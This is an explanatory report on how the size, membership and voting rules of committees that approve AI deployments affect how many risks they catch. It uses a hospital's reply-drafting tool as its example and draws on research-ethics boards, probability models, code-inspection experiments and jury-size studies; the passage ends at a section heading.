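# Small Review Panels and Large Committees for Approving AI Deployments

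## What deployment reviews do and how large they are

A deployment review is a group's decision on whether an organisation may use an AI system, and on what conditions. Hospitals, companies and government agencies hold such reviews, and some have set up a standing group to do so, usually called an AI review board or an AI governance committee. These groups differ a good deal in size. In this report, a small panel has up to five voting members and a large committee has ten or more. For groups of six to nine, the report gives the number. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether a larger group notices dangers that a smaller one overlooks, or how far that depends on its members and the question they have to answer. Such a test would vary the size of an AI approval body and count the risks it missed. Most of the evidence comes from older committees that approve medical research, laboratory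 work or software changes.

### A hospital reviews a reply-drafting tool

UC San Diego Health, a university hospital system in California, began using AI in the spring of 2023 to draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors, according to *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* (2025), an article from inside the health system. The tool comes from Epic, which makes electronic health records. The Maryland Health Care Commission (2025) says the software drafts a reply using information from the patient's record, such as current prescriptions and recent results, and a clinician reviews the draft before sending it.

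At one health system described by This Week Health, a trade outlet, staff request a tool through the ordinary IT system. Reviewers check whether the product contains AI, weigh its likely benefits and risks, and assign it to a tier. A little more than half of the requests count as low risk and get a light review. Tools that make patient-facing decisions, or that run with less human oversight, get a more rigorous evaluation and need a monitoring plan. Another hospital committee, featured in a sponsored American Hospital Association article (2026), has a fast track for administrative tools that play no part in diagnosis, clinical decision support or other direct care.

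A reply-drafting tool is hard to classify under either scheme. It does secretarial work and a clinician signs off every message, but a message may tell a patient whether to keep taking a drug. So whoever sorts the requests makes a safety judgement, quite possibly alone, before the committee meets.

The committee usually mixes professions. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a systematic review from 2026, found that the literature generally recommends including data scientists, AI developers, clinicians, ethical and legal experts, and patient representatives. Some of the proposals it covers divide the work among subpanels under an executive committee, which makes committee size hard to define, since a committee of fifteen may leave the monitoring plan to three people.

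The members have a fair amount to check in the drafting tool. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review from November 2026, lists translation, reading level, urgency, treatment instructions and warning symptoms as points that need particular care. It also covers a favourable study that an applicant might well cite, in which health professionals preferred a chatbot's answers to physicians' answers in 78.6% of evaluations. However, the 195 questions in that study came from a public online forum, without complete clinical histories, and the chatbot's answers were much longer. The members also have harms other than wrong medical content to consider. Some of the studies in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* counted replies that seemed unfriendly or perpetuated bias.

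Safety depends heavily on the clinician who reads the draft, and the evidence on that safeguard is mixed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots among them, few clinicians used the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports more use at a hospital outside the English-speaking world. Clinicians there used the draft as a template for 58% of messages, and physicians who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of it. This could mean that the drafts were good, or that some clinicians had stopped checking closely. The percentages alone can't show which, so someone on the committee has to think to ask.

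In San Diego the members argued over whether to tell patients about the AI. The arguments against, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*, were that clinicians already use other shortcuts when they write and that a notice might worry people. The committee decided to tell them. Each AI-drafted reply now carries a line stating that part of the message "was generated automatically" and that a named physician reviewed and edited it. The tool therefore went into use with a condition, an outcome between plain approval and refusal.

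Monitoring follows approval. The committee in the American Hospital Association article asks for readiness checks before launch, confirmation of staff training and data security, performance measures, incident reports, a yearly re-evaluation and a new review after major upgrades. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, another review from November 2026, adds a rollback plan for high-risk tools, which is a procedure for returning to the old way of working. In the American Hospital Association's example, the tool's "business owner" reports the results to the committee, so the committee relies on information from the department that wanted the tool, much as it did at the application stage.

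### Finding risks and judging them

The San Diego committee's members already knew that patients might not realise a machine had drafted their reply, but they disagreed about what this called for. They were judging a risk, which means deciding whether a known danger is acceptable given the benefits and any conditions the group can impose. Finding a risk instead requires someone to notice a problem, for example that the tool draws on medication lists that are often weeks out of date, or that its Spanish drafts tend to drop a warning.

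A larger group can find more risks if the extra members know different things and speak up, because one person is enough to find a risk. If the ninth member is a pharmacist and the only one who knows how unreliable the medication lists are, adding that person changes the result. Extra members add little where the group has a shared blind spot, which is a risk that no member can see because all lack the same knowledge or rely on the same source. Ten physicians who have all read the same vendor summary are not much more likely than two to spot what the vendor left out.

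It is less clear that adding members improves judgment. An eleventh member is unlikely to bring a fact that settles how to weigh patients' worry against clinicians' time. A larger group can represent more of the people the decision affects and dilute one member's eccentric views, but its members may still know nothing about the danger that matters. Extra members also take up staff hours and leave each person less time to speak.

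The voting rule determines what happens to a risk that only one member has found. Under an any-objection rule, that member's objection is enough to stop or return a proposal. Under a majority rule, more than half of the members must object to stop it, so that member has to persuade colleagues who have never seen the problem. The any-objection rule looks much less attractive for disagreements about values, since it lets the most cautious member overrule everyone else. The decision question, which the body must formally answer, also matters. A group that must answer "Is this safe to release?" can reach a judgment without ever listing what might go wrong.

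### Why misses are hard to count

A catch is a real risk that the review identifies and acts on before approval. A miss is a real risk that gets through because nobody identified it or nobody acted on it. A false alarm is an objection to something that would have done no harm.

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress from the US Government Accountability Office, describes a review board's failure in a drug trial. In 2002 a 47-year-old man died at a Texas research centre while taking an experimental antipsychotic, after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhoea, a rapid heartbeat and kidney failure. The drug's warning label listed some of these effects, but the board had failed to make sure that participants heard about them. Federal investigators looked into the board's conduct after the man died. If he had recovered, the failure might well have gone unrecorded.

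Rare harms are even harder to count. Suppose, for illustration, that one AI-drafted reply in 100,000 leads to serious harm, and that a hospital sends 20,000 of them a year. The hospital should expect one case every five years, and its chance of seeing none in the first year is about 82%. If 200 hospitals used the tool at that rate, a plausible number since hundreds of institutions have adopted the one that San Diego introduced, about 40 patients a year would come to serious harm. In any given year, more than 160 of the 200 committees could find nothing wrong in their own records. The rest would find a case only if staff traced the injury back to the draft, which they may not do if the injury appears months later.

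False alarms leave even less evidence, because nobody learns what a refused tool would have done. Catches are somewhat easier to confirm, but someone still has to judge whether a danger that never materialised was real. Testers can avoid these problems by planting a known flaw in a proposal and seeing which reviewers notice it, but the result covers only the kind of flaw they thought of.

### The older committees

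An institutional review board (IRB), usually called a research ethics committee outside the United States, approves research on human subjects. The US Code of Federal Regulations requires an IRB to have at least five members of varying backgrounds, including someone with mainly scientific concerns, someone with mainly nonscientific concerns, and someone with no tie to the institution. Its rules for trials under the Food and Drug Administration set the same minimum and add that the members may not all belong to one profession. An IRB can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and the institution's officials cannot approve a study that the IRB has not approved.

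A board must have at least five members, but fewer can make a decision. A majority of the members must attend, including a nonscientist, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. On a five-member board, three people can meet and two can approve. For certain listed kinds of minimal-risk research, and for minor changes to approved studies, the chair or one experienced reviewer may approve alone, but only a convened meeting may refuse. Some boards are much larger. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences says in *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance* that its boards have "substantially more than 5" members because of the number of studies they review.

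An institutional animal care and use committee (IACUC) does the same job for research on animals, and two sets of federal rules give it different minimum sizes. The Animal Welfare Act rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)* section, requires a chair and at least two other members, including a veterinarian and an outsider. The National Institutes of Health's *Public Health Service Policy on Humane Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2015) requires at least five members at institutions with Public Health Service funding, although the 1985 statute behind that policy requires only three. The five must include a veterinarian, a scientist who works with animals, a nonscientist and an outsider, and one person may fill more than one of these roles. Cameron University's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee* has five members.

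Mohan, Barbee and Silk (2018), in *Contribution of the Breadth and Depth of IACUC Membership to Experimental Design*, describe what each member should add: the veterinarian knows about pain relief and housing, the scientist knows about sample sizes and controls, and the nonscientist and the outsider bring a public view and can insist on plain language. The paper argues for what members could contribute but does not measure what they do contribute. The committee can withhold approval, and officials cannot overrule that decision. Any member may demand that the full committee review a proposal; if nobody does, a single designated member may approve it. The full committee decides by majority, so one worried member can force a discussion but not a refusal.

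A hospital ethics committee advises clinicians, patients and families on hard cases, such as whether to withdraw life support, and often helps write hospital policy. No US federal rule fixes its size or membership. Hospitals commonly appoint physicians, nurses, a social worker, a chaplain, a lawyer and someone from the community, so the full committee can be large even where two or three members handle an individual case. Its advice is generally not binding, so it usually cannot veto a decision.

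An institutional biosafety committee, or IBC, approves laboratory work with engineered genes or dangerous organisms. Where the rules require its approval, work cannot begin without it. NIH (2024) requires at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. Together they must be able to "identify any potential risk to public health or the environment", which is unusually direct wording about finding risks. Specialists, such as an expert in plant or animal containment, join when the research requires them. Virginia Tech (2019) lists seven roles that its committee must fill where they apply and three more that NIH recommends, so a committee with a different person in each role would have ten members.

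NIH proposed a replacement for these rules in August 2026. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) keeps the five members and the two outsiders, but would let one or a few members approve certain lower-risk experiments on the committee's behalf. The current rules do not permit this, according to a comparison by NIH (2026).

A change advisory board (CAB) reviews changes to an organisation's live computer systems, such as a database upgrade. Its membership tends to vary with the change and may include operations staff, security staff, developers and the departments that use the system. There is no general legal minimum number of members. The board formally advises a manager who makes the decision, but in many organisations a change cannot go ahead without the board's approval.

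Federal rules for committees that review human subjects research, animal research and biosafety include a minimum of five members. The rules include reasons for the mix of members but not for the number. AI review boards in US hospitals and companies have no comparable federal minimum and vary widely in size.

### How AI deployment differs

IRBs and animal committees approve a specific plan, and researchers must normally get approval before changing it. IRBs re-examine the riskier studies at least once a year, and animal committees carry out a complete review at least every three years. With purchased AI, the vendor often changes the product. The Maryland Health Care Commission noted that Epic expected to significantly update the drafting tool's tone and style within a year, so the version a committee tested may no longer be in use by its next annual review. US regulators let medical device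 manufacturers specify certain modifications in advance, along with the methods for validating them. *From scanner to scalpel*, a September 2026 article, describes this arrangement but adds that in many health systems individual organisations still make the key decisions about validation and oversight.

The uses of an AI system are also harder to specify. An animal researcher must state the species, the approximate number of animals and exactly what will happen to them. Patients can write to their doctor about anything, from a repeat prescription to chest pain, so a committee can test a drafting tool on only a sample of messages. Under IRB rules, members should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. The same limit would suit AI badly, because a review would leave out the effects of hundreds of hospitals relying on one drafting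 tool.

Finally, an IRB or an animal committee can suspend work that goes wrong, and a hospital can switch off the drafting tool, although it cannot recall messages already sent. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download them, and the developer cannot retrieve those copies even if a committee later reverses its approval. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can still withdraw it, so a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more opportunity to correct a mistake.

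## What probability theory says about adding reviewers

Suppose a hospital's reply-drafting tool has one real flaw, such as a tendency to drop a warning from its Spanish drafts, and each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing it. The 30% is invented, since nobody appears to have measured the actual rate for AI reviews. How much better twelve reviewers are than four depends mainly on how many of them have to object before the group acts.

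### When one objection is enough

Call the chance that one reviewer notices the flaw p. The reviewer then misses it with probability 1 − p. If n reviewers work independently, so that one person's miss makes another's neither more nor less likely, the chance that they all miss it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them notices is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw (p = 0.3), at least one of four reviewers will notice it 76% of the time, and at least one of twelve will notice it 99% of the time. Under an any-objection rule, these are also the catch rates, provided that whoever notices the flaw speaks up. Each additional reviewer helps less than the one before. The second adds 21 percentage points, and the twelfth adds about half a point.

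The same formula applies to false alarms. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless proposal, four reviewers stop or return 19% of harmless proposals and twelve stop or return 46%. Whether the extra reviewers are worth having depends on how common real flaws are. If ten of 100 proposals are seriously flawed, four reviewers catch 7.6 of the ten on average and hold up about 17 harmless proposals, while twelve catch 9.9 and hold up about 41. The eight extra reviewers catch about two more flawed proposals and delay about 25 more harmless ones. A hospital might accept this for a tool that adjusts drug doses, but probably not for one that books meeting rooms.

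### When a majority must object

Under a majority rule, three of the four reviewers must object to block approval, or seven of the twelve. If each reviewer still has a 30% chance of catching the flaw, the group of four now catches it 8% of the time and the group of twelve 4% of the time, both much less often than a single reviewer deciding alone. The twelve do worse even though they need a smaller share of objectors (58% against 75%). If a tie also blocks approval, as it does on an IRB, the figures rise to 35% for four and 12% for twelve.

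The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the theorem behind this pattern in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version. A group with an odd number of members, to avoid ties, chooses between two options, one of them correct. Each member independently has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. When each member is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three members is right 78% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven is right 92% of the time.

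When each member is right less than half the time, adding members makes the majority less likely to be right. If each member is right 30% of the time, a majority of three is right 22% of the time and a majority of eleven 8%. As a group grows, the share of members who notice the flaw gets closer to 30%, so two members in a group of three will sometimes notice it, but 51 in a group of a hundred almost never will.

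If one proposal in ten is flawed, a reviewer who notices 30% of flaws and clears 95% of harmless proposals gives the right answer 88.5% of the time. A very large majority-rule committee of these reviewers would approve everything, so it would be right about the 90% of proposals that are harmless and wrong about every flawed one. Applying Condorcet's theorem to the 88.5% figure would wrongly predict a nearly perfect committee, because the theorem assumes a single error rate. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) explains that a reviewer can make two kinds of error, missing a danger or objecting to something harmless, and that the two rates can be very different. *A Generalized Condorcet Jury Theorem with Two Independent Probabilities of Error* (Kirstein and v. Wangenheim, 2010) raised the same problem earlier.

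A chance below one half is quite plausible for a competent reviewer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that very specific truths are hard to recognise. For example, it is easier to see that the climate will warm than that it will warm by 2.3 degrees. Similarly, most reviewers would agree that a drafting tool will make mistakes, but few would think of missing warnings in Spanish.

### Requiring two or three objections

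A group can also set its threshold somewhere between one objection and a majority. Marshall and colleagues show that, for a group to beat its individual members on catches and false alarms at once, the share of objectors it requires must lie between the individual false-alarm rate and the individual catch rate. In the running example, that means between 5% and 30%. One objection out of four falls in this range, and so do one, two or three out of twelve. In very large groups any threshold inside the range works well, but in groups this small the exact choice matters a good deal:

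| Objections needed | Flaws caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 76% | 19% |
| 1 of 12 | 99% | 46% |
| 2 of 12 | 91% | 12% |
| 3 of 12 | 75% | 2% |
| 3 of 4 (majority) | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 7 of 12 (majority) | 4% | under 0.1% |

Twelve reviewers who need two objections to block a deployment catch more flaws and raise fewer false alarms than four who need one. If the twelve need three objections, they catch about as many flaws as the panel of four, with roughly a tenth of the false alarms. A large committee can therefore use its extra members to filter out mistaken objections as well as to find more flaws. Marshall and colleagues find that thresholds below a majority suit situations where the danger is rare or false alarms are relatively harmful, because sensible individuals then raise the alarm sparingly.

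However, the calculation assumes that several people can notice the flaw. If only the committee's pharmacist can, a two-objection rule lets the flaw through unless the pharmacist convinces somebody else. Convincing somebody is easy when the evidence is a printout of a wrong prescription and much harder when it is a hunch from twenty years of practice. *The more the merrier* (Amir et al., 2018) studied how group performance depends on demonstrability, roughly how easily people can recognise a correct answer once someone proposes it. Larger groups did worse on some problems of low demonstrability. The any-objection rule removes the need to convince anyone else, but only if the group treats an unexplained worry as an objection.

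### Less effort and uneven expertise

The calculations so far assume that each member has the same chance, p, of noticing the flaw, whatever the size of the group. In practice, people on a large committee may read less carefully because they expect someone else to do it. If p falls from 0.3 on a panel of four to 0.1 on a committee of twelve, the committee catches the flaw 72% of the time, less often than the panel. If its members still raise false alarms at the old rate, it also raises more of them than the panel does. But the committee catches the flaw less often only if p falls below about 0.11, a drop of nearly two-thirds.

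*An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* found lower individual effort in teams, although the task was mapping a crisis rather than reviewing a deployment. *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2009) models a committee whose members all want the right decision, but for whom gathering information takes effort. In this model, the best committee has a finite size and a larger one can do worse, though the loss is small.

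A larger randomly chosen committee is also more likely to include someone with a particular expertise. If one potential reviewer in five knows how clinical language gets mistranslated, and the hospital draws from a large pool, a panel of four has a 59% chance of including such a person (1 − 0.8^4) and a committee of twelve has a 93% chance. The hospital can guarantee that expertise on a panel of any size by reserving a seat for it.

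An expert on the panel may still overlook the flaw. Suppose that only experts can notice it and that each does so 80% of the time. Four random members then catch it 50% of the time, and twelve catch it 88% of the time. Reserving one of the four seats for an expert also raises the rate to 88%, so for this flaw it improves detection about as much as adding eight random members.

Reserving seats for specialists requires somebody to know in advance which expertise the review will need. A random committee of twelve might, by chance, include a former medical interpreter whom nobody had thought to invite. A panel of four also cannot reserve a seat for each subject when a tool raises questions of privacy, drug safety, translation, security and billing. The panel can call in outside specialists, as biosafety committees do for unusual research, but only once its members recognise the need.

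Under a majority rule, less able reviewers who join the panel can outvote those who noticed a flaw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this trade-off, in which a larger group cancels out more individual errors but has a lower average ability. Under an any-objection rule, a weak reviewer cannot override anyone else's objection, so the main drawback of adding one is more false alarms.

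### Shared blind spots

Independence is probably the least realistic assumption. Members who read the same application tend to make the same mistakes, even if they vote in secret and never speak to each other, because evidence that misleads one member will probably mislead others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such shared influences common causes, which include evidence, training and even a noisy room.

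Suppose each reviewer's average chance of noticing a flaw is still 30%, but one flaw in five is invisible to everybody because the vendor left it out of the documents. Each reviewer then has a 37.5% chance of noticing any of the other flaws. Four reviewers catch 68% of all flaws, twelve catch 80%, and a hundred would still catch 80%. To catch more, the hospital needs a new source of information, such as its own test of the tool on Spanish messages.

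Copying the chair has a different effect. Suppose each other member adopts the chair's view half the time and otherwise judges independently, and everyone again has a 30% chance of noticing the flaw unaided. The catch rate drops from 76% to 57% for four reviewers and from 99% to 88% for twelve. The larger group's rate falls less because more of its members still judge independently.

Theorists have tried to preserve Condorcet's result by assuming that votes are independent given their common causes. But some common causes are misleading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and members faced with misleading evidence are usually wrong. The encyclopedia describes a more modest theorem, which assumes only that members tend to be competent, meaning that competence any given distance above one half is at least as likely as competence the same distance below it. Majorities in larger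 groups are then still more reliable than those in smaller ones, but their reliability levels off at the chance that the shared evidence supports the right answer, plus half the chance that it supports neither answer. A big committee that relies entirely on a vendor's summary can therefore become at most about as reliable as the summary.

This also changes how much weight a unanimous vote deserves. *When consensus acquits* analyses courts whose judges may all be subject to the same distorting influence, and concludes that the best rule may treat unanimity as suspect. Its example is the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant when every judge voted to convict. Twelve quick approvals from a hospital committee may all rest on the same document, so the chair might reasonably ask who has tried the tool, rather than reject it.

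Discussion can improve a group's judgement or make it worse. Members who share what they know give everyone more information, but their judgements also become more alike, and a misleading claim can spread to the whole group.

### Models in which small groups do best

In some models, a small group decides more accurately than either a single person or a large group. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (Kao and Couzin, 2014) models animals choosing by majority between two options, such as two feeding sites. Each animal relies on either a cue it samples independently or a cue that looks the same to the whole group. In a deployment review, the independent cue might be a reviewer's own trial of the tool, and the shared cue might be the vendor's summary.

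Suppose each reviewer relies on a personal trial 60% of the time and on the summary otherwise, and that both sources are right 60% of the time. In a very large group, 36% of the members will vote correctly based on their own trials. If the summary is right, the 40% who rely on it raise the correct vote to 76%. If it is wrong, the correct vote stays at 36% and the group errs. The large group is therefore right 60% of the time, no more often than the summary or a single reviewer. A group of nine is right 65% of the time, the best any size achieves with these numbers. It is small enough that members with correct trial results sometimes form a majority by luck, even when the summary is wrong.

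In general, larger groups keep improving towards certainty only if more than half of their members can be expected to hold correct independent information. If each trial is right 60% of the time, more than 83% of members must rely on their own trial to meet this condition. A shared summary can therefore decide the outcome even if only a quarter of the committee trusts it.

When Kao and Couzin varied the reliabilities and the members' habits across all the values the model allows, larger groups were always better in only 31% of cases. The share rose to 50% if members always used the more reliable cue, and fell to about 8% if disturbances also affected everyone's independent information at once. These are percentages of the cases possible in the model, and nobody knows where real committees fall among them. When the shared cue is barely better than a coin toss, the best small group does far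 better than a huge one but hardly better than a single member.

Marshall and colleagues say that large groups level off in Kao and Couzin's model for much the same reason as in their own: a majority rule is the wrong rule for the situation. This is a reason to doubt that size is the real problem. Another possible remedy is to divide the group. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* examines animal groups made up of subgroups, which in effect behave like smaller groups. The subgroups lose some information, but this can improve the decision by reducing the influence of the shared cue. Subpanels on a hospital committee might have a similar effect if each gathers its own evidence, though nobody designed the model for hospitals.

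Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, reach a similar conclusion by considering many decisions instead of one. Most questions are easy, meaning that the average member is more likely right than wrong, but a few are surprisingly difficult and most members get them wrong. The group can't tell in advance which sort it faces. If e is the proportion of easy questions, its average accuracy is:

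e × (accuracy on easy questions) + (1 − e) × (accuracy on difficult questions)

Adding members raises accuracy on easy questions and lowers it on difficult ones. Moderately sized groups are most accurate when individuals are better than chance overall and are further above chance on easy questions than below it on difficult ones. Galesic (2017), in *Social learning strategies*, finds this pattern in data on elections, medicine, economics and general knowledge, and concludes that groups of five to nine can match or beat larger ones. The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, puts the best size at around five to seven randomly selected members.

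In the medical data, individuals were right on 81% of easy questions and 41% of difficult ones. If 60% of questions are easy, a value Galesic uses for illustration, one person is right 65% of the time, a majority of seven 71%, a majority of eleven 70%, and a very large group 60%. A hospital would therefore gain almost nothing by cutting a committee from eleven to seven, and the model gives a stronger reason to avoid committees of a hundred than committees of a dozen.

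It also has little bearing on any-objection rules. In these models, a difficult question is one that most people get wrong, so a majority vote gets it wrong too. If one objection is enough and each reviewer has a 41% chance of noticing a flaw, eleven independent reviewers catch it more than 99% of the time. This rule also produces more false alarms, which the models do not count separately.

### Staying silent because others are silent

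All of these calculations assume that members vote for what they believe. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) analyzes jurors who vote strategically, even though they all want a correct verdict. When a conviction must be unanimous, one juror's vote changes the outcome only if all the others vote guilty. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt may therefore reason that if their vote matters, all the others must have seen signs of guilt, and so vote guilty too. Unanimity can then produce more wrongful convictions than other rules, and the chance of convicting an innocent person can rise with the size of the jury.

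An any-objection rule has the same structure, because approval requires that nobody object. In the earlier example, reviewers notice 30% of flaws and object to 5% of harmless proposals, and one proposal in ten is flawed. A reviewer who spots something worrying should put the chance of a real flaw at 40%. If three colleagues have looked honestly and found nothing, the chance falls to 21%. If eleven have, it falls to about 2%. An objection changes the outcome only when no one else objects, so a strategic reviewer has much more reason to stay silent on a committee of twelve than on a panel of four.

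Not all reviewers can reason this way at once, because if they all stay silent whatever they see, their silence is no longer evidence. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, jurors sometimes vote against their own evidence. As a result, the risk of error does not approach zero under a unanimity rule as the jury grows, but it does under rules that require only a fixed fraction of votes short of unanimity.

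It is doubtful that real people do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many voters are unable or unwilling to make such calculations, and that even a slight preference for honesty can outweigh them, since a single vote in a large group rarely decides anything. The model also leaves out discussion. In Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), Feddersen describes later research on how voting rules affect the incentive to talk, and says unanimity seems to encourage discussion less than some had thought.

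Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) argued that unanimity performs well once the model includes mistrials or lets jurors talk before they vote. Voting honestly can then be each juror's best choice when the others do the same. Deployment reviews are usually closer to this version, because members talk first and an objection often sends the proposal back for changes instead of ending it. A reviewer who can ask for a test on fifty Spanish messages has less reason to keep quiet than one who must either approve the tool or end the project.

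The defence is weaker when members want different things. *Consistency and Communication in Committees* (Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement, 2013) cites Coughlan's finding that, in the standard model, members with conflicting preferences will not fully share what they know. The paper changes the model so that the consistency of members' information also matters, and honest sharing then becomes possible in many cases. On a hospital committee, a department head who wants the tool running by spring and a safety officer who would answer for an injury may both have reasons to withhold information before the vote.

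## Experiments on group size, membership and discussion

The calculations in the last section mostly assume that each extra reviewer works as hard as the others and tells the group what they find. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mainly on students, mock jurors and software developers. Code inspection most resembles a deployment review, because the inspectors look for unknown flaws in something people are about to use.

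### Code inspections by one, two and four reviewers

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, studied 88 inspections carried out over 18 months by developers at Lucent Technologies who were writing software for a telephone switching system. For each piece of code, about 300 lines on average, the researchers chose at random whether one, two or four people would review it, and drew the reviewers from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Some pieces went to one team and some to two separate teams. The reviewers read the code alone, then met its author to agree on a list of defects.

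Pairs found more defects per thousand lines than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than pairs. Two pairs working separately did no better than one team of four.

While reading alone, each member of a four-person team found about as many defects as each member of a pair, and reviewers rarely found the same ones. Four people should therefore have brought nearly twice as many defects to the meeting. However, four-person teams dismissed a larger share of the problems that members raised in meetings. Porter and colleagues suspect that some of the dismissed problems were real, in which case the teams discarded defects that the extra reviewers had found. Some filtering was useful, since only 13% of the problems that reviewers noted while reading alone were true defects.

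Chance could also explain the result. The main comparison was between 13 inspections by teams of four and 26 by pairs. Nobody knew how many defects each piece of code contained, so the researchers had to assume it was all about equally faulty. *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1997), a follow-up by the same researchers, reported a large amount of unexplained variation, which suggests that something other than team structure strongly influenced the results. The experiment is good evidence against relying on one reviewer, but much weaker evidence that the third and fourth reviewers add nothing.

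It also provides little evidence about adding people with different knowledge, such as a hospital adding a pharmacist to a group of three physicians. The reviewers had similar backgrounds, no checklists and no special roles.

The meetings found some defects that nobody had noticed alone, about 30% of the total, compared with about 5% in an earlier industrial study of design inspections that Porter and colleagues cite. Calculations that treat reviewers as independent leave out this benefit.

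### Juries of six and twelve

Juries are the best source of experiments on groups as large as many AI committees. *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size* (Saks and Marti, 1997) combined 17 studies that compared juries of six and twelve, covering 2,061 juries and about 15,000 jurors. The juries of twelve were more likely to include members of minority groups, deliberated longer and failed to reach a verdict more often. They may also have remembered testimony more accurately, but only two of the studies compared this, according to *In Honor of Walter O. Weyrauch* (Smith and Saks, 2008).

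It is less clear that juries of twelve reached better verdicts. Researchers usually can't tell whether a verdict is correct, so they show the same trial to many mock juries and see how often each size of jury reaches the most common verdict. The juries of twelve were slightly more consistent, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Smith and Saks report this even though they argue for juries of twelve.

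They also describe a later experiment in which Horowitz and Bordens showed a videotaped civil trial to 567 people. Juries of twelve recalled more of the relevant evidence than smaller juries, relied less on irrelevant material and varied less in the punitive damages they awarded. Remembering evidence is also useful in a deployment review, where a warning on page 40 of the vendor's documents may be the only sign of a problem.

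A dissenter is also more likely to have an ally on a larger jury. Smith and Saks say having an ally matters more than the ratio of dissenters to the majority, so one dissenter among six is easier to pressure than two among twelve. If one person in five shares a particular doubt, a random group of six has a 34% chance of including at least two of them, and a group of twelve has a 73% chance. A larger panel could therefore help a reviewer whose worry is hard to prove.

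The evidence on whether larger juries deadlock more often is mixed. In Roper's *Jury Size and Verdict Consistency*, an experiment with 110 mock juries, the larger ones did. Boyce (2021), in *Has the research changed regarding the importance of jury size?*, cites research from the early 2000s that found no detectable difference. Boyce also describes a model in which twelve jurors who are easily swayed by each other can agree as readily as six.

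Comparisons of real juries can also mislead because courts may use smaller juries for less serious cases. In court records from Portland, Oregon, juries of six and twelve seemed to take very different amounts of time to agree. According to Boyce, the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the severity of the crime, the complexity of the case and other factors.

Group size has a much clearer effect on membership. *Brief of Steven G. Calabresi* (Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 277 civil trials in Cook County, Illinois, where 25% of the jury pool was Black. There were no Black jurors on 28.1% of the six-person juries, compared with 2.1% of the twelve-person juries. Random selection would have left about 18% and 3% without a Black juror. Unlike a court, a hospital can avoid such gaps by reserving seats.

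The brief supports a Florida defendant in a case that may change the law. The US Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to decide whether states may use six-person juries in criminal cases, as ABC News reported in *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors* (2026). The Court has since allowed the federal government to take part in the oral arguments, according to Law360's *Justices Let DOJ Argue In Case Over Criminal Jury Size*.

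One clear disadvantage of larger juries is that the most talkative members take up even more of the discussion. *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue* (Fay, Garrod and Carletta, 2000) compared groups of five and ten. Members of the smaller groups were influenced most by the people they had exchanged views with, while members of the larger groups were influenced most by the dominant speaker. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies notes in *Twelve (not so) angry men* that natural conversations rarely involve more than one speaker and three listeners.

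Researchers at the University of Portsmouth divided groups of twelve into groups of four for part of the discussion. Boyce reports that the members felt they had contributed more, but this doesn't show that they made better decisions.

### Averaging several small groups

Dividing a large group had a measurable benefit in an experiment reported in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017). At an event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people first wrote answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

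The average of four group answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 individual first answers. The researchers repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 100 students in groups of five. The average of four of these groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the first answers from Buenos Aires.

Discussion appears to have caused the improvement, because averages of people's second answers barely improved for questions they had not discussed. Discussion made the answers within each group more alike but increased the differences between groups, which helped the groups' errors cancel out. The answers from one or two groups were no better than the average of their own members' first answers, but the answers from three groups were better.

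A hospital could use this method to estimate how often a drafting tool makes a dangerous mistake. Three panels of four people might discuss the test results separately and then average their estimates. The method is less suited to finding flaws. Averaging can offset high estimates with low ones, but it can't reveal a flaw that all three panels overlooked. If only one panel finds a flaw, the hospital should act on the finding rather than discount it because the other two missed it.

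In the Lucent experiment, two pairs that inspected the same code found almost entirely different defects, yet together they found no more than a single team of four. This gives little reason to expect that separate panels would find more flaws by combining their lists than one panel of the same total size.

### Facts that only one member knows

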